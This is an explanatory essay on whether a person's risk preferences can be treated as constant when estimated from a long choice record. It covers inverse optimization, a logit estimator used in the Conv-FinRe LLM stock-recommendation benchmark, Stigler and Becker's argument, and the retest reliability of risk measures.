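# Can a person's risk preferences be treated as constant when they are estimated from a long record of choices?

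## A risk preference inferred from choices

Risk preference is the amount of expected return that a person gives up to avoid risk. For example, a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing pays $50 on average. A person who values the toss the same as a certain $40 gives up $10 of expected payment to avoid the uncertainty, and economists call that person risk averse. Someone who values the toss at exactly $50 is risk neutral, and someone who would choose it over a certain $55 is risk seeking.

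Few people can name this amount for their own savings. Researchers and financial firms therefore ask about it indirectly, through questionnaires and hypothetical gambles, or infer it from what people have done with their money. *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization* (Yu, Wang and Dong, 2020) describes how automated investment advisers categorise their clients and assign each one to the nearest of a few preset risk levels. Other systems work from a record of past decisions, and many of them fit one or two numbers to the whole record. These numbers describe the person fairly if the preference stayed constant over the period the record covers.

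### Return, variance and drawdown

Economists represent preferences numerically with a utility function, a formula that gives higher scores to the options a person prefers. In Harry Markowitz's 1952 theory of portfolio choice, an investment's score is its expected return minus a penalty on the variance of its returns. Variance is the average squared distance of the returns from their mean. A stock that swings by 10% a day has a far higher variance than one that swings by 1%, even if both end the year at the same price. The size of the penalty differs between people. It is a latent parameter, which an analyst cannot observe and has to infer from a person's choices.

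Variance does not depend on the order in which gains and losses arrive. Suppose two stocks start at $100, and each gains 10% on two days and loses 10% on two days. The first alternates, going to $110, $99, $108.90 and $98.01. The second gains twice and then loses twice, going to $110, $121, $108.90 and $98.01. Their mean returns, variances and final prices are identical, but the first stock was never more than 10.9% below an earlier high, while the second ended 19% below its high.

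Maximum drawdown captures this difference. Magdon-Ismail and Atiya (2004), in *Maximum Drawdown*, define it as the largest loss from a market peak to a market low. Fund managers use it widely, according to *Drawdown* (2014). Unlike volatility and the other conventional risk measures, it depends on the path of prices, as *The Temporal Dimension of Risk* (2015) explains. An investor may mind volatility and drawdown to different degrees, so some models give each its own penalty. Here λ is volatility sensitivity, the penalty a person puts on variance, and γ is drawdown sensitivity, the penalty on maximum drawdown.

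### Working backwards from a decision

Ordinary optimization finds the best decision given a goal and some constraints. In inverse optimization, the analyst takes the decisions as given and looks for the parameters under which they would have been optimal, or nearly so. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, call the assumed decision process the forward model and the search for its parameters the inverse model.

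A person's risk aversion can be inferred from how they divide savings between a safe account and a stock fund. Suppose they score each division by its expected return minus half of θ times its variance, where θ is their risk aversion. The best share to hold in the fund is then the fund's expected return above the safe rate, divided by θ times the fund's variance. *Risk Preferences and Efficiency of Household Portfolios* (Capponi and Zhang, 2020) starts from this relation. Suppose the fund is expected to return 6 percentage points more than the safe account, with a standard deviation of 20% (a variance of 0.04). Someone who holds half of their savings in the fund then has a θ of 0.06 / (0.5 × 0.04) = 3, and someone who holds three quarters has a θ of 2. The calculation also assumes that the investor shares the analyst's forecast of return and variance.

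If one person holds half their money in the fund in June and three quarters in July, with the forecast unchanged, no single θ makes both decisions optimal. Chan and colleagues distinguish two responses to this kind of problem. Classical inverse optimization requires a perfect fit, so it would return no answer here. Data-driven inverse optimization allows an imperfect fit and minimises a loss, a measure of how far the observed decisions lie from the optimal ones, sometimes with an added term that favours certain parameter values. *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data* (Cha, Pham and colleagues, 2025) uses the squared distance between the observed and optimal portfolios as its loss. With that loss, the best single estimate for June and July is θ = 2.4, which would have put 62.5% in the fund.

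The estimate of 2.4 matches neither month. It is a sensible average if the investor's preference stayed the same and was carried out imprecisely, but if the investor became bolder in July, they never had a preference of 2.4. The two holdings don't show which explanation is right. An analyst who fits a single θ assumes the first, and Cha and colleagues observe that most inverse optimization in finance is static in this way.

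### The Conv-FinRe estimator

Conv-FinRe (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example with more data and a fuller model of choice. It is a benchmark for large language models that recommend stocks. Most recommendation benchmarks score a model on whether it names what the user went on to choose. Wang and colleagues objected that investors often act on short-term noise or emotion, so a model could score well by copying their mistakes. They also wanted to compare recommendations with the choice that would follow from the user's own attitude to risk, so they needed to express that attitude as a pair of numbers.

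They assume that user *i* gives each stock *s* at decision *t* the utility

U = r − λv − γd

where r is the stock's mean return over the preceding seven days, v the variance of those returns and d the maximum drawdown in the same window. All three are standardised across the stocks on offer: an r of 1 means a return one standard deviation above the average of the menu at that moment. The parameters λ and γ therefore penalise risk relative to the other stocks available, which affects what it means for them to stay constant. A λ of zero describes a person who ignores volatility. Nothing in the fitting procedure rules out negative values, which would describe a person drawn to it.

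People do not always choose the option with the highest score, so the model adds a random term to each utility. If these terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), a simple formula gives the probability of each choice, as Rodríguez, in *The Conditional Logit Model*, sets out:

P(s) = exp(U of s) / sum of exp(U) over all stocks on offer

This is the logit model. R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 from the assumption that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are present. That assumption can fail. In Rodríguez's example, half of a town's commuters take the train, a quarter take a red bus and a quarter take a blue bus. If the blue bus stops running, its riders would presumably switch to the red one, so train and bus would each carry half the commuters. The logit formula instead predicts two train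 riders for every bus rider. It can make the same error with a menu of stocks that contains close substitutes, such as two steady consumer companies.

Analysts also have to set the size of the random term by convention. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* shows that choices reveal only the product of a coefficient and the noise scale, so analysts normally set the scale to 1 and estimate the coefficients. Conv-FinRe also fixes the weight on return at 1. This assumes that every participant responds equally strongly to recent return relative to noise, so λ and γ have to absorb any differences in how consistently people choose.

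### One choice worked by hand

Take a menu of three stocks with these standardised values:

| Stock | Return r | Variance v | Drawdown d |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | −1.2 | −0.8 | −1.3 |

Stock A rose most last week and was the roughest ride; C did worst and was the calmest. For a person with λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, the utility of A is 1.2 − 0.5 × 1.4 − 0.3 × 1.1 = 0.17. The same sum gives 0.24 for B and −0.41 for C. The exponentials are 1.185, 1.271 and 0.664, and they add up to 3.120. Dividing each by the total gives a 38% chance of choosing A, 41% for B and 21% for C. Other parameter values give other probabilities:

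| λ | γ | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72% | 22% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 12% | 46% | 42% |

Estimation uses these probabilities in reverse. Wang and colleagues look for the λ and γ that make the choices a person actually made as probable as possible. In practice they minimise

L(λ, γ) = −(sum over t = 1 to T of log P(choice made at t)) + α(λ² + γ²)

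The sum is the log-likelihood of the record, and T is the number of decisions in it. The last term is a penalty whose strength, α, the analyst sets. It shrinks both parameters towards zero, which represents indifference to risk, and keeps a few odd choices from producing extreme estimates. Data-driven inverse optimization has this same form, a loss plus a term that favours some parameter values. A statistician would call this model a penalised conditional logit.

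Suppose a person meets the three-stock menu twice and picks A once and C once. Leaving the penalty aside, the loss is 3.06 with both parameters at zero, 2.52 with the middle pair and 2.99 with the most cautious pair. The middle pair has the lowest loss, even though it makes B the most likely choice and the person never picked B. The order of the two choices doesn't affect the loss, because the loss is a sum over choices. Shuffling a whole record, while keeping each choice with the market data of its day, would therefore leave the fitted λ and γ unchanged. A person who turned cautious halfway through gets the same estimate as one who made the same choices in alternation. The estimate discards information about the order of choices, and this makes it biased when the preference changes.

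The middle pair would also fit a person who chose at random, because it brings the three utilities close together and so predicts a nearly even split. With the weight on return fixed at 1, the model has no other way to represent indifference. The estimator can therefore fail to distinguish moderate risk aversion from inattention.

Wang and colleagues explicitly base the sum on the assumption that λ and γ are "time-invariant". Both parameters are indexed by person but not by date, so the result is a pooled estimate with one pair of values for a person's whole record.

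### Ten people and 23 decisions

The data come from ten participants, who first filled in a questionnaire on their finances, investment experience and attitude to risk. Wang and colleagues modelled it on the suitability checks that European and American regulators require. The participants then used an investment simulator with ten S&P 500 stocks, ranging from Procter & Gamble, Merck and Verizon, which move little with the market, to Tesla, which moves about twice as much as the market. Prices covered the thirty trading days from 6 August to 17 September 2025. Each decision needed seven days of earlier prices, so each person's record contains 23 decisions. At each step the participant bought stock and saw the return and volatility of the resulting portfolio.

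Wang and colleagues generated written conversations from these 230 decisions. An opening interview conveys the questionnaire answers in ordinary language. At each later step, three simulated advisers recommend stocks. One ranks them by the fitted utility, one by recent gains, and one by the person's fitted risk penalty alone. The language model under test then ranks all ten stocks. It receives advice derived from λ and γ, but not the values themselves.

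The table gives the main results for the seven models tested. The utility score compares a model's ranking with the best possible ranking under the fitted utility. It gives extra weight to the top places, and a perfect score is 1. The hit rate is the share of decisions in which the model ranked the user's actual choice first. The last three columns give Kendall's τ for each adviser, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures agreement between two rankings.

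| Model | Utility score | Hit rate | τ, utility | τ, recent gains | τ, risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
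| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| XuanYuan3-70B | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.15 |

Newer models have superseded all seven, so the individual scores matter less than the pattern. Llama-3.3 came closest to the fitted utility but ranked the user's choice first in only 36% of cases. XuanYuan3, a model trained further on financial text, ranked it first in 54% but tied for the lowest utility score. Wang and colleagues conclude that giving sound advice and imitating the user diverge.

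That conclusion depends on the fitted utility being a good stand-in for what each person wanted, and the scores are little help in judging whether it is. A random ranking scores 0.73, which compresses the differences among the top scores. Every model's agreement with the utility adviser is also within 0.03 of its agreement with the adviser who looks only at recent gains. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a trending market, in which stocks with strong recent returns also dominate the utility calculation. In such a month, a ranking by last week's return would resemble the utility ranking for many values of λ and γ, whether or not those values were right for the person.

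The models also differed in how they used the conversation history. When given the earlier exchanges, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 moved closer to the fitted utility, mostly within the first ten steps. Qwen2.5 and XuanYuan3 moved further away, and Wang and colleagues call them "behavioral overfitters" that mistake noisy actions for stable wishes. Wang and colleagues assume here that the wishes were stable, which matters whenever advisers are judged against a fixed target.

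### What the agreement score can show

Wang and colleagues checked the fitted numbers with the participants. Financial experts turned each pair of values into a short description of the person's risk tolerance, and the participants rated how well it matched their reasoning and feelings when they chose stocks. The average rating was 7.8 on a scale from 0 to 9, with little variation between people. This is decent evidence that the descriptions were not badly wrong. It would be stronger with a comparison, such as participants' ratings of someone else's description, because a mild description of a moderately careful investor might seem accurate to nearly everyone.

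The score provides almost no evidence that preferences stayed constant, because each participant gave a single rating to a single description of the whole period. If someone chased gains in August and turned careful in September, the fit would give middling values, the experts would describe a balanced investor, and the participant could honestly call that an accurate description of the whole month. To detect the change, Wang and colleagues would have had to fit the early and late decisions separately and ask about each half. With eleven or twelve choices in each half, the two estimates would have been so imprecise that only a large shift would have stood out.

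The loss sums over all 23 decisions, so the λ and γ behind the "rational" ranking at the third decision also reflect the twenty choices that came afterwards. A model tested at that point has seen only two past decisions, but the benchmark scores it against a target based partly on the person's later choices. This does no harm if the preference is constant, since later choices are more evidence about the same two numbers, but if it changed, the early targets describe a preference the participant did not yet have. The paper also reports no test of the fitted values on decisions left out of the fit, which would have been the most direct check on whether values estimated from one part of the record apply to another.

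In their review of earlier work, Wang and colleagues cite Capponi and Zhang for evidence that risk preferences change over time. Capponi and Zhang used month-end holdings from 1991 to 1996 for 54,141 accounts at a large American discount broker to compute a risk aversion coefficient for each account in each month, nearly two million in all. The coefficients were higher for older investors and in months when the VIX, an index of the stock market volatility implied by option prices, was high.

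The age finding is limited evidence of change because the broker recorded age when the account was opened, so the analysis compares older and younger households rather than following anyone as they grow older. The VIX finding compares accounts with themselves over time, but market conditions account for only about 4% of the variation in that analysis. The coefficient also depends on estimates of market return and volatility, so it can change while the investor does nothing. Capponi and Zhang's study gives some reason to doubt that risk preferences stay constant over six years of changing markets. It is only loosely relevant to a single month of simulated trading, where slow change would have had little time to appear.

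### Why analysts fix the parameter

The simplest reason to treat risk preferences as constant is that data are scarce. Twenty-three choices are enough to estimate λ and γ roughly. Separate values for each decision would mean estimating 46 unknowns from 23 observations, and very different sequences of values would fit equally well unless the analyst limited how fast they could change. Constancy is the strictest such limit. Cha and colleagues prove that their fixed-parameter estimator approaches the true value as the record grows, provided that market conditions vary enough and that one unchanging set of parameters generated all the decisions. Under these conditions, a longer record is always better. If the parameters changed, a longer record can add more decisions from a period when the person had different preferences.

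A fixed pair is also easy to use. With it, the same formula can rank the stocks on any menu, and an expert can describe it in a paragraph that a client can read and object to. A profile that does not change between meetings is very useful to a firm that has to show that its advice suits the customer.

Wang and colleagues hold risk preference constant mainly to separate what an investor lastingly wants from what the investor happens to do on a nervous day. Conv-FinRe treats whatever one pair of parameter values can explain as preference and the rest as noise, including any real change of mind during the record. Yu and colleagues hold risk preference constant within each decision but let it differ from one decision to the next, so a deviation that Conv-FinRe would treat as noise can appear in their estimates as a change in the investor's preference.

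## What it means for a risk preference to stay constant

Wang and colleagues assume that each participant's λ and γ stay the same from the first decision to the last. This is what economists usually mean by a stable preference. Golsteyn and Schildberg-Hörisch (2017) explain in *Challenges in Research on Preferences and Personality Traits* that economic theory defines stability at the level of the individual. If a person's incentives and constraints have not changed, economists therefore attribute any change in the measured preference to error. Other researchers use "stable" for weaker claims, and evidence for those claims does not establish that any one person's λ stayed the same.

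### Four claims about stability

Psychologists mostly study rank-order stability, which a trait has if the people who score highest on it now also score highest later, even if everyone's score has changed. Other studies follow the population average, which can stay the same while individuals change in opposite directions. Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2019), in *Risk Attitudes, Sample Selection and Attrition in a Longitudinal Field Experiment*, distinguish a preference that is itself stable from one that is a stable function of other variables, meaning that it changes with them according to a fixed rule. These variables might be the person's wealth, age or reference point (the level of wealth from which the person counts gains and losses).

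Suppose three investors, Ana, Ben and Carla, have λ values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in January. Their savings are $300,000, $150,000 and $100,000, so each λ equals 90,000 divided by the person's savings. The table shows four ways the year could go, with savings changing only in the last two.

| By December | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average | What stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (January values) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | |
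| All three become more careful | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 | Rank order |
| Ana and Carla trade places | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Average |
| Savings double and Carla leaves the study | 0.3 | 0.6 | – | 0.45 | Each person's λ, and rank order |
| Savings become $100,000, $75,000 and $150,000 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | The rule linking λ to savings |

Constancy for each person is the strictest claim about the values themselves. If nobody's λ changes and nobody joins or leaves, the rank order and the average cannot change either. But a constant rank order or average does not imply that each person's λ is constant. If Ana and Carla swap values, for example, the distribution of λ stays the same, but an adviser who relied on the January values would give both of them bad advice.

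Danish field experiments show that risk preferences can be constant in one sense but not in another. In *LOST IN STATE SPACE*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008) measured the risk preferences of a representative group of Danish adults and repeated the task with many of them over 17 months. Individual preferences varied somewhat, but participants did not generally become more or less cautious. The results also suggested that risk preferences depended on personal finances, as they would if a fixed rule linked a person's preferences to their changing finances.

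Harrison and colleagues ran a later experiment with 413 Danes in autumn 2009 and retested about half of them by October 2010. The average Dane was risk averse both times. The correlation between a person's risk aversion in the two rounds was 0.36 under expected utility theory, the standard economic model, and 0.69 under a model that also lets people overweight or underweight probabilities. Both analyses used the same choices, so how stable individuals appear depends partly on the model the analyst fits.

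The average also depends on who takes part. Fewer than a quarter of the people Harrison and colleagues invited came to the first round. Without a correction for who joined and who returned, the expected utility estimate of the average Dane's risk aversion in that round would have been about twice as high.

The balance between the two parameters can also change. *Four types of change and self-other agreement on change in personality traits* includes "ipsative" change, a change in the pattern of traits within one person, among the kinds that psychologists study. An investor who stops minding daily swings but starts to dread long falls has a lower λ and a higher γ, and a single score for overall caution might not change.

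### Ways a preference can move

A parameter can also follow different paths over time. Suppose an investor has a λ of 0.4 at age 45. If λ rises by 0.01 a year and reaches 0.7 at 75, the preference drifts. If a flood destroys the investor's house and λ jumps permanently to 0.8, that is a one-off shift. If λ is 0.4 in calm markets but 0.9 in every crash, returning to 0.4 each time the market settles, the preference is regime-dependent. Finally, λ might fluctuate briefly around a stable trait, at 0.5 after a bad night's sleep and 0.3 on a cheerful morning, while averaging 0.4 year after year. In *Risk Preference*, Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018) ask whether risk preference is about as stable as intelligence or closer to an emotional state.

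The best way to use a long record depends on which of these paths the preference follows. If it drifts, recent decisions are the best guide to the next one. If it depends on the regime, a decision from the last crash, ten years ago, may be more informative in a new crash than one from last week. If it only fluctuates around a stable trait, every decision is equally useful for estimating that trait.

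A short record may not show how a person's risk preference is changing. If the record contains one crash and ends before the recovery, a preference that varies with market conditions looks the same as one that has shifted permanently. Similarly, caution that fades over five years looks permanent in a one-year record but brief in a forty-year one.

### Stigler and Becker's argument

The best-known defence of constant preferences comes from two Chicago economists. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, wanted economists to stop explaining behaviour by changes in taste. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. Their argument runs as follows:

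1. People do not want most market goods for their own sake. They combine them with time and skill to produce things they do want, such as health, prestige or the enjoyment of music.
2. Their tastes for these underlying things stay the same.
3. Each underlying thing has a "shadow price", which is what it costs the person in money and time to produce a little more of it. The price depends on skill, knowledge and past consumption, among other things.
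4. When shadow prices or incomes change, a person with constant tastes buys different goods.
5. A change in what someone buys is therefore not proof of a change in taste.

Stigler and Becker's main example is music. They argue that people who hear a lot of good music tend to want more of it because listening builds skill, not because their tastes change. If a beginner needs an hour to get as much enjoyment as a practised listener gets in half an hour, practice has halved the time that enjoyment takes, and people seek more of it when it takes less time. Heroin has the opposite effect, because each use makes later euphoria harder to produce. Users whose demand for euphoria falls only slightly in response will take more heroin and get less euphoria from it.

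The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can prove directly. They defend it as the more productive assumption. A change of taste can explain any behaviour after the fact, whereas an explanation based on prices must be consistent with the rule that people buy less of a good when its price rises. Their theory also yields predictions, for example that a tax should have little effect on addicts' use of a harmful substance and a larger effect on a beneficial habit.

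They did not apply the argument to risk. In their conclusion, they list attitudes to risk among the subjects they left out, and call the literature on them "one of the richest sources of ad hoc assumptions concerning tastes".

### Whether the argument protects λ and γ

The same argument applies to an investor who loses her job. Suppose that before the job loss she has $100,000 in savings and expects future wages worth another $100,000 today, which she regards as safe. Her risk aversion, θ, is 6 when applied to her total wealth, so she wants a quarter of that wealth, or $50,000, in the stock fund from the earlier example. An analyst who sees only her savings finds half of them in the fund and infers a θ of 3.

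If she then loses the job for good, her total wealth falls to $100,000 and she wants $25,000 in the fund. The analyst now sees a quarter of her savings there and infers a θ of 6, twice the earlier estimate, even though her taste for risk hasn't changed.

The preferences that stay constant in Stigler and Becker's account are not the parameters that researchers fit. Becker's own description of the method supports this distinction. In *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior* (1976), he wrote that the preferences he assumed to be stable concern fundamental aspects of life, such as health and prestige, which need not have a stable relation to market goods. The λ and γ in Conv-FinRe are weights on the recent price statistics of ten stocks. Stigler and Becker could be right about underlying tastes even if these weights changed whenever a person's circumstances did.

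Someone who defends constancy could add the person's circumstances to the model. This works in the job example, where the estimate is 6 both times once the analyst counts future wages as wealth. The claim is then that the person follows a fixed rule, and the analyst needs to know both the rule and its inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the functions linking goods to what people want from them are very difficult to determine. The utility formula in Conv-FinRe has no term for wages, savings, or the stocks a participant already owns.

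The defender could instead claim that risk preferences are constant only while a person's circumstances stay the same. Six weeks is probably short enough to assume this for wages. The assumption is less safe for the portfolio, because the participants kept buying. Someone who already holds a lot of Tesla has a reason to avoid buying more, even if their feelings about risk haven't changed, and the model can represent that only as a higher penalty or as noise.

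The argument can also become circular, because an analyst can always suppose that some unseen circumstance changed. Becker conceded that assuming hidden costs completes his approach in an "almost tautological" way. He compared this to physicists assuming unobserved uses of energy to preserve the conservation law, and argued that the test is whether the completed theory makes useful predictions. In the job example, it usefully predicts that the investor will put half of her savings back into the fund if she finds equally good and secure work. If she keeps only a quarter there, the analyst has to find another hidden cost or accept that her taste changed. Attributing a change in behaviour to a changed circumstance explains almost nothing unless the analyst can measure that circumstance separately from the behaviour.

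Philosophers have also questioned whether fundamental tastes must stay fixed. Dietrich and List (2011) observe that standard models of rational choice leave no room for genuine preference change, and offer a model in which it can happen without new information. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* compares three models of increasing generality. In the first, only new information changes preferences. In the second, prior beliefs can also change, and in the third, fundamental desires can change too. An investor who sells after learning that a stock is riskier than she thought fits the first model. If she knew the risk all along but has come to mind it more, only the third describes her.

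### Schildberg-Hörisch's middle position

Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, treats stability as an empirical question and concludes that individual risk preferences persist over time, but without the perfect stability that standard economic theory assumes. She proposes describing a preference parameter as a distribution whose mean is fairly stable but can move. The parameter also varies systematically around that mean, and this variation differs from random error because it has identifiable causes.

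The framework allows for gradual change over a lifetime, for the effects of economic crises and natural disasters, and for temporary effects of emotion, stress or depleted self-control. For example, a person's mean λ could be 0.5 at age 40 and 0.6 at 60, with values about 0.2 higher under severe stress at either age. The framework borrows from personality psychology the idea that people's rank order on a trait can be stable while their levels of it change.

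A model in which risk preference varies around a mean that can itself move fits the evidence better than a single fixed number, but it predicts less. It does not specify how fast the mean can move or how long a deviation can last before it counts as a change in the mean. An analyst who sees two cautious years could call them either a temporary deviation or a lasting change. Unless the analyst sets such limits in advance, the model is open to Stigler and Becker's complaint that unstable tastes can explain anything. Golsteyn and Schildberg-Hörisch themselves wrote in 2017 that an overall theory of preference change was lacking.

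The apparent stability of the mean also depends on how risk preference is measured. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* found that behavioural measures were considerably less stable than self-reports, which is a problem for any method that relies on choices alone.

### Constant in which units

Even a perfectly constant λ is constant only in the units of the model. Because Wang and colleagues standardise return and variance at every step, an analyst who wants to know how much actual return a person would give up to avoid a unit of actual variance has to undo the standardisation:

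raw trade-off = λ × (spread of returns / spread of variances)

The spreads are standard deviations across the stocks on the menu. Suppose the spread is 0.4 percentage points for the stocks' mean daily returns and 2 squared percentage points for their variances. A person with a λ of 0.5 then gives up 0.5 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.1 percentage points of daily return to avoid one unit of variance.

Suppose every daily return triples. The spread of returns rises to 1.2, and because variance depends on squared returns, the spread of variances rises ninefold, to 18. With λ still at 0.5, the raw trade-off is 0.5 × 1.2 / 18 = 0.033, a third of what it was. In standardised units the options barely change, so a person with constant λ and γ makes nearly the same choices in the more volatile market. An investor who kept the raw trade-off at 0.1 would move towards less volatile stocks, and her λ would rise to 1.5.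 Conv-FinRe would rate her as three times as sensitive to volatility, while an analyst working in raw units would report no change.

The conversion works differently for γ, because drawdowns roughly triple when returns triple, leaving the raw trade-off between return and drawdown almost unchanged. In raw units, a person with constant λ and γ therefore puts less weight on variance relative to drawdown in a volatile market than in a calm one.

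A change in a single stock's variance can have a similar effect. If nine stocks have a variance of 1 and Tesla's rises from 5 to 9, the spread of variances doubles from 1.2 to 2.4. Unless the spread of returns also changes, the raw penalty on variance halves for all ten stocks, including the nine whose variance did not change.

The right units for a person depend on how they think about risk. Someone comparing the stocks on a screen may well judge risk relative to the menu, whereas someone who needs the money for next year's rent has reason to think in dollars. The choice of units doesn't change how participants rank by λ at any one step, because they all faced the same market and the conversion multiplies everyone's λ by the same number.

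## How much measured risk preferences change over months, years and decades

The most direct test of constancy is to measure the same people again and correlate the two sets of scores. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compiles 74,264 of these retest correlations, covering 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 respondents in 57 samples from 33 long-running studies. The correlations compare every pair of survey rounds up to 20 years apart, separately for men and women and for each age group.

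The three kinds of measure are people's descriptions of their own willingness to take risks, their reports of how often they do risky things, and tasks in which they choose between gambles. The choice tasks most resemble the records from which analysts infer λ and γ, but they supply only 1,674 of the correlations. They are also by far the least reliable, meaning that random error accounts for most of the differences between people's scores.

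| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability (95% interval) | Average correlation with others of its kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-described willingness | "Are you generally a person who is willing to take risks?" | 0.61 (0.52–0.70) | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency | Number of alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 (0.42–0.78) | 0.21 |
| Choice task | Share of risky choices in a lottery task | 0.25 (0.17–0.34) | 0.20 |

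Investment tasks were somewhat more reliable (0.33) than other choice tasks, and insurance tasks were the least reliable (0.21). Even questionnaires about mood are more reliable than these tasks. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that a tightly structured task may limit how much personal tendencies affect choices, and that some people may misunderstand the numbers. People who describe their own willingness to take risks can also draw on memories of many past occasions, whereas a task records only what they do that day.

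### Error and change in a retest correlation

Suppose a choice task has a retest correlation of 0.2 over a year. This doesn't mean that most people's preferences changed. Each score consists of a true score, which is what the task would show without random error, plus an error. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, and the spread of scores stays the same, then

retest correlation = reliability × correlation between the true scores

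A single retest can't show whether a low correlation comes from unreliable measurement or from real change in preferences. The retest correlation is the reliability multiplied by the true-score correlation, so a reliability of 0.25 and a true-score correlation of 0.8 give 0.2. The result would be the same with a reliability of 0.2 and perfectly stable preferences, or with a reliability of 0.8 and preferences that had changed greatly, with a true-score correlation of 0.25.

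Retests at several intervals can, because random error lowers the correlation equally at every interval, while lasting change lowers it more as time passes. Bagaïni and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the correlations:

r(t) = R × [1 − c × (1 − sᵗ)]

Here t is the number of years between measurements and R is the reliability. The parameter c is the share of reliable differences between people that comes from changing factors, and s describes how well those factors persist from one year to the next. The table shows the curve for c = 0.4 and s = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration.

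| Years between measurements | Correlation of true scores | Retest, self-described willingness (R = 0.61) | Retest, choice task (R = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

True preferences change equally in the last two columns, but the retest correlation falls by 0.24 for the question and 0.10 for the task. Bagaïni and colleagues found this pattern in real data: correlations fell substantially with time, but less for choice tasks than for self-reports. An unreliable measure starts with a lower correlation, so the same change in preferences reduces it by less. The smaller fall for choice tasks therefore does not show that the preferences behind choices are steadier. The study's estimates of change were similar for all three kinds of measure, with some change and considerable long-term stability.

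Self-described willingness to take risks was most stable in middle age and less stable among the young and the old, the same pattern seen in major personality traits. Choice tasks showed no clear age pattern, although their low reliability would have made any pattern look weaker. Differences between studies explained 18.8% of the variation in the correlations between repeated measurements, while the time between measurements explained only 6.8%.

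The model also counts fast changes in preferences as random error. If a person's willingness to take risks rises and falls within days, the effect is gone by the next survey round. A reliability of 0.25 therefore does not put a firm limit on how much preferences fluctuate from day to day.

### When someone gives a different answer

People often change their answers even to simple questions about money. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,712 American households where the same person answered a four-level question about financial risk in 2007 and again in 2009. The retest correlation was 0.47, and 41% chose a different level the second time, though the average barely moved. The financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some people's preferences may really have changed. But the correlation was only a little higher, at 0.54, among 109 people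 in Berlin who rated their willingness to take financial risks twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. A third of them changed their rating by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 10.

Bakshi and colleagues used a standard correction to work out how much a new answer should count. It starts from the answer that a person's age, income and other known facts would predict, then moves only part of the way towards the answer they gave:

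weight on the answer = (reliability − share predicted by the facts) / (1 − share predicted by the facts)

The calculation uses the retest correlation of 0.47 as the reliability. The facts predicted 21% of the variation in answers, so the weight on an answer is (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33. An answer one level higher should therefore raise the estimate by a third of a level.

Seven large language models then gave investment advice on 800 of these households, with only the risk answer changed between requests. When a household's answer had changed, the recommended share in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical request moved it by about 4 points at most. Discounting the answer for its unreliability would have reduced the swings by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3.

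The correction treats all change over the two years as error. If the true scores correlated at 0.8, the reliability would be 0.47 / 0.8 = 0.59 and the weight would rise to 0.48. An adviser who assumed constancy would then give too little weight to a real change in the client. Asking the client can help. In a scripted test, one clarifying question cut the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client corrected the answer, and the models still responded to changes that the client confirmed.

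### The case for a long record

Errors partly cancel when an analyst averages several measurements. If one measurement has reliability R, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k of them:

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Averaging ten measurements that each have a reliability of 0.25 gives a reliability of 2.5 / 3.25 = 0.77. Averaging keeps the true differences between people and divides the error variance by ten, so error falls from three quarters of the total variance to less than a quarter. For investment tasks, where a single measurement has a reliability of 0.33, the result is 0.83. A long record can therefore turn a poor measure of risk preference into a good one, which is the strongest statistical reason to pool many choices into one estimate.

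A measurement here means a whole task session. Most of the choice tasks that Bagaïni and colleagues reviewed combine several choices, yet the tasks' average reliability is only 0.25. The 23 decisions in a Conv-FinRe record are therefore probably closer to one or two measurements than to 23.

The formula also assumes that the measurements are parallel, which means that each person has the same true score every time and that the errors are unrelated and equally large. If the ten measurements are instead a year apart and true preferences change as in the illustration above, the average accounts for 46% of the differences in people's current preferences. That is more than the 25% from one measurement but less than the 77% the formula gives.

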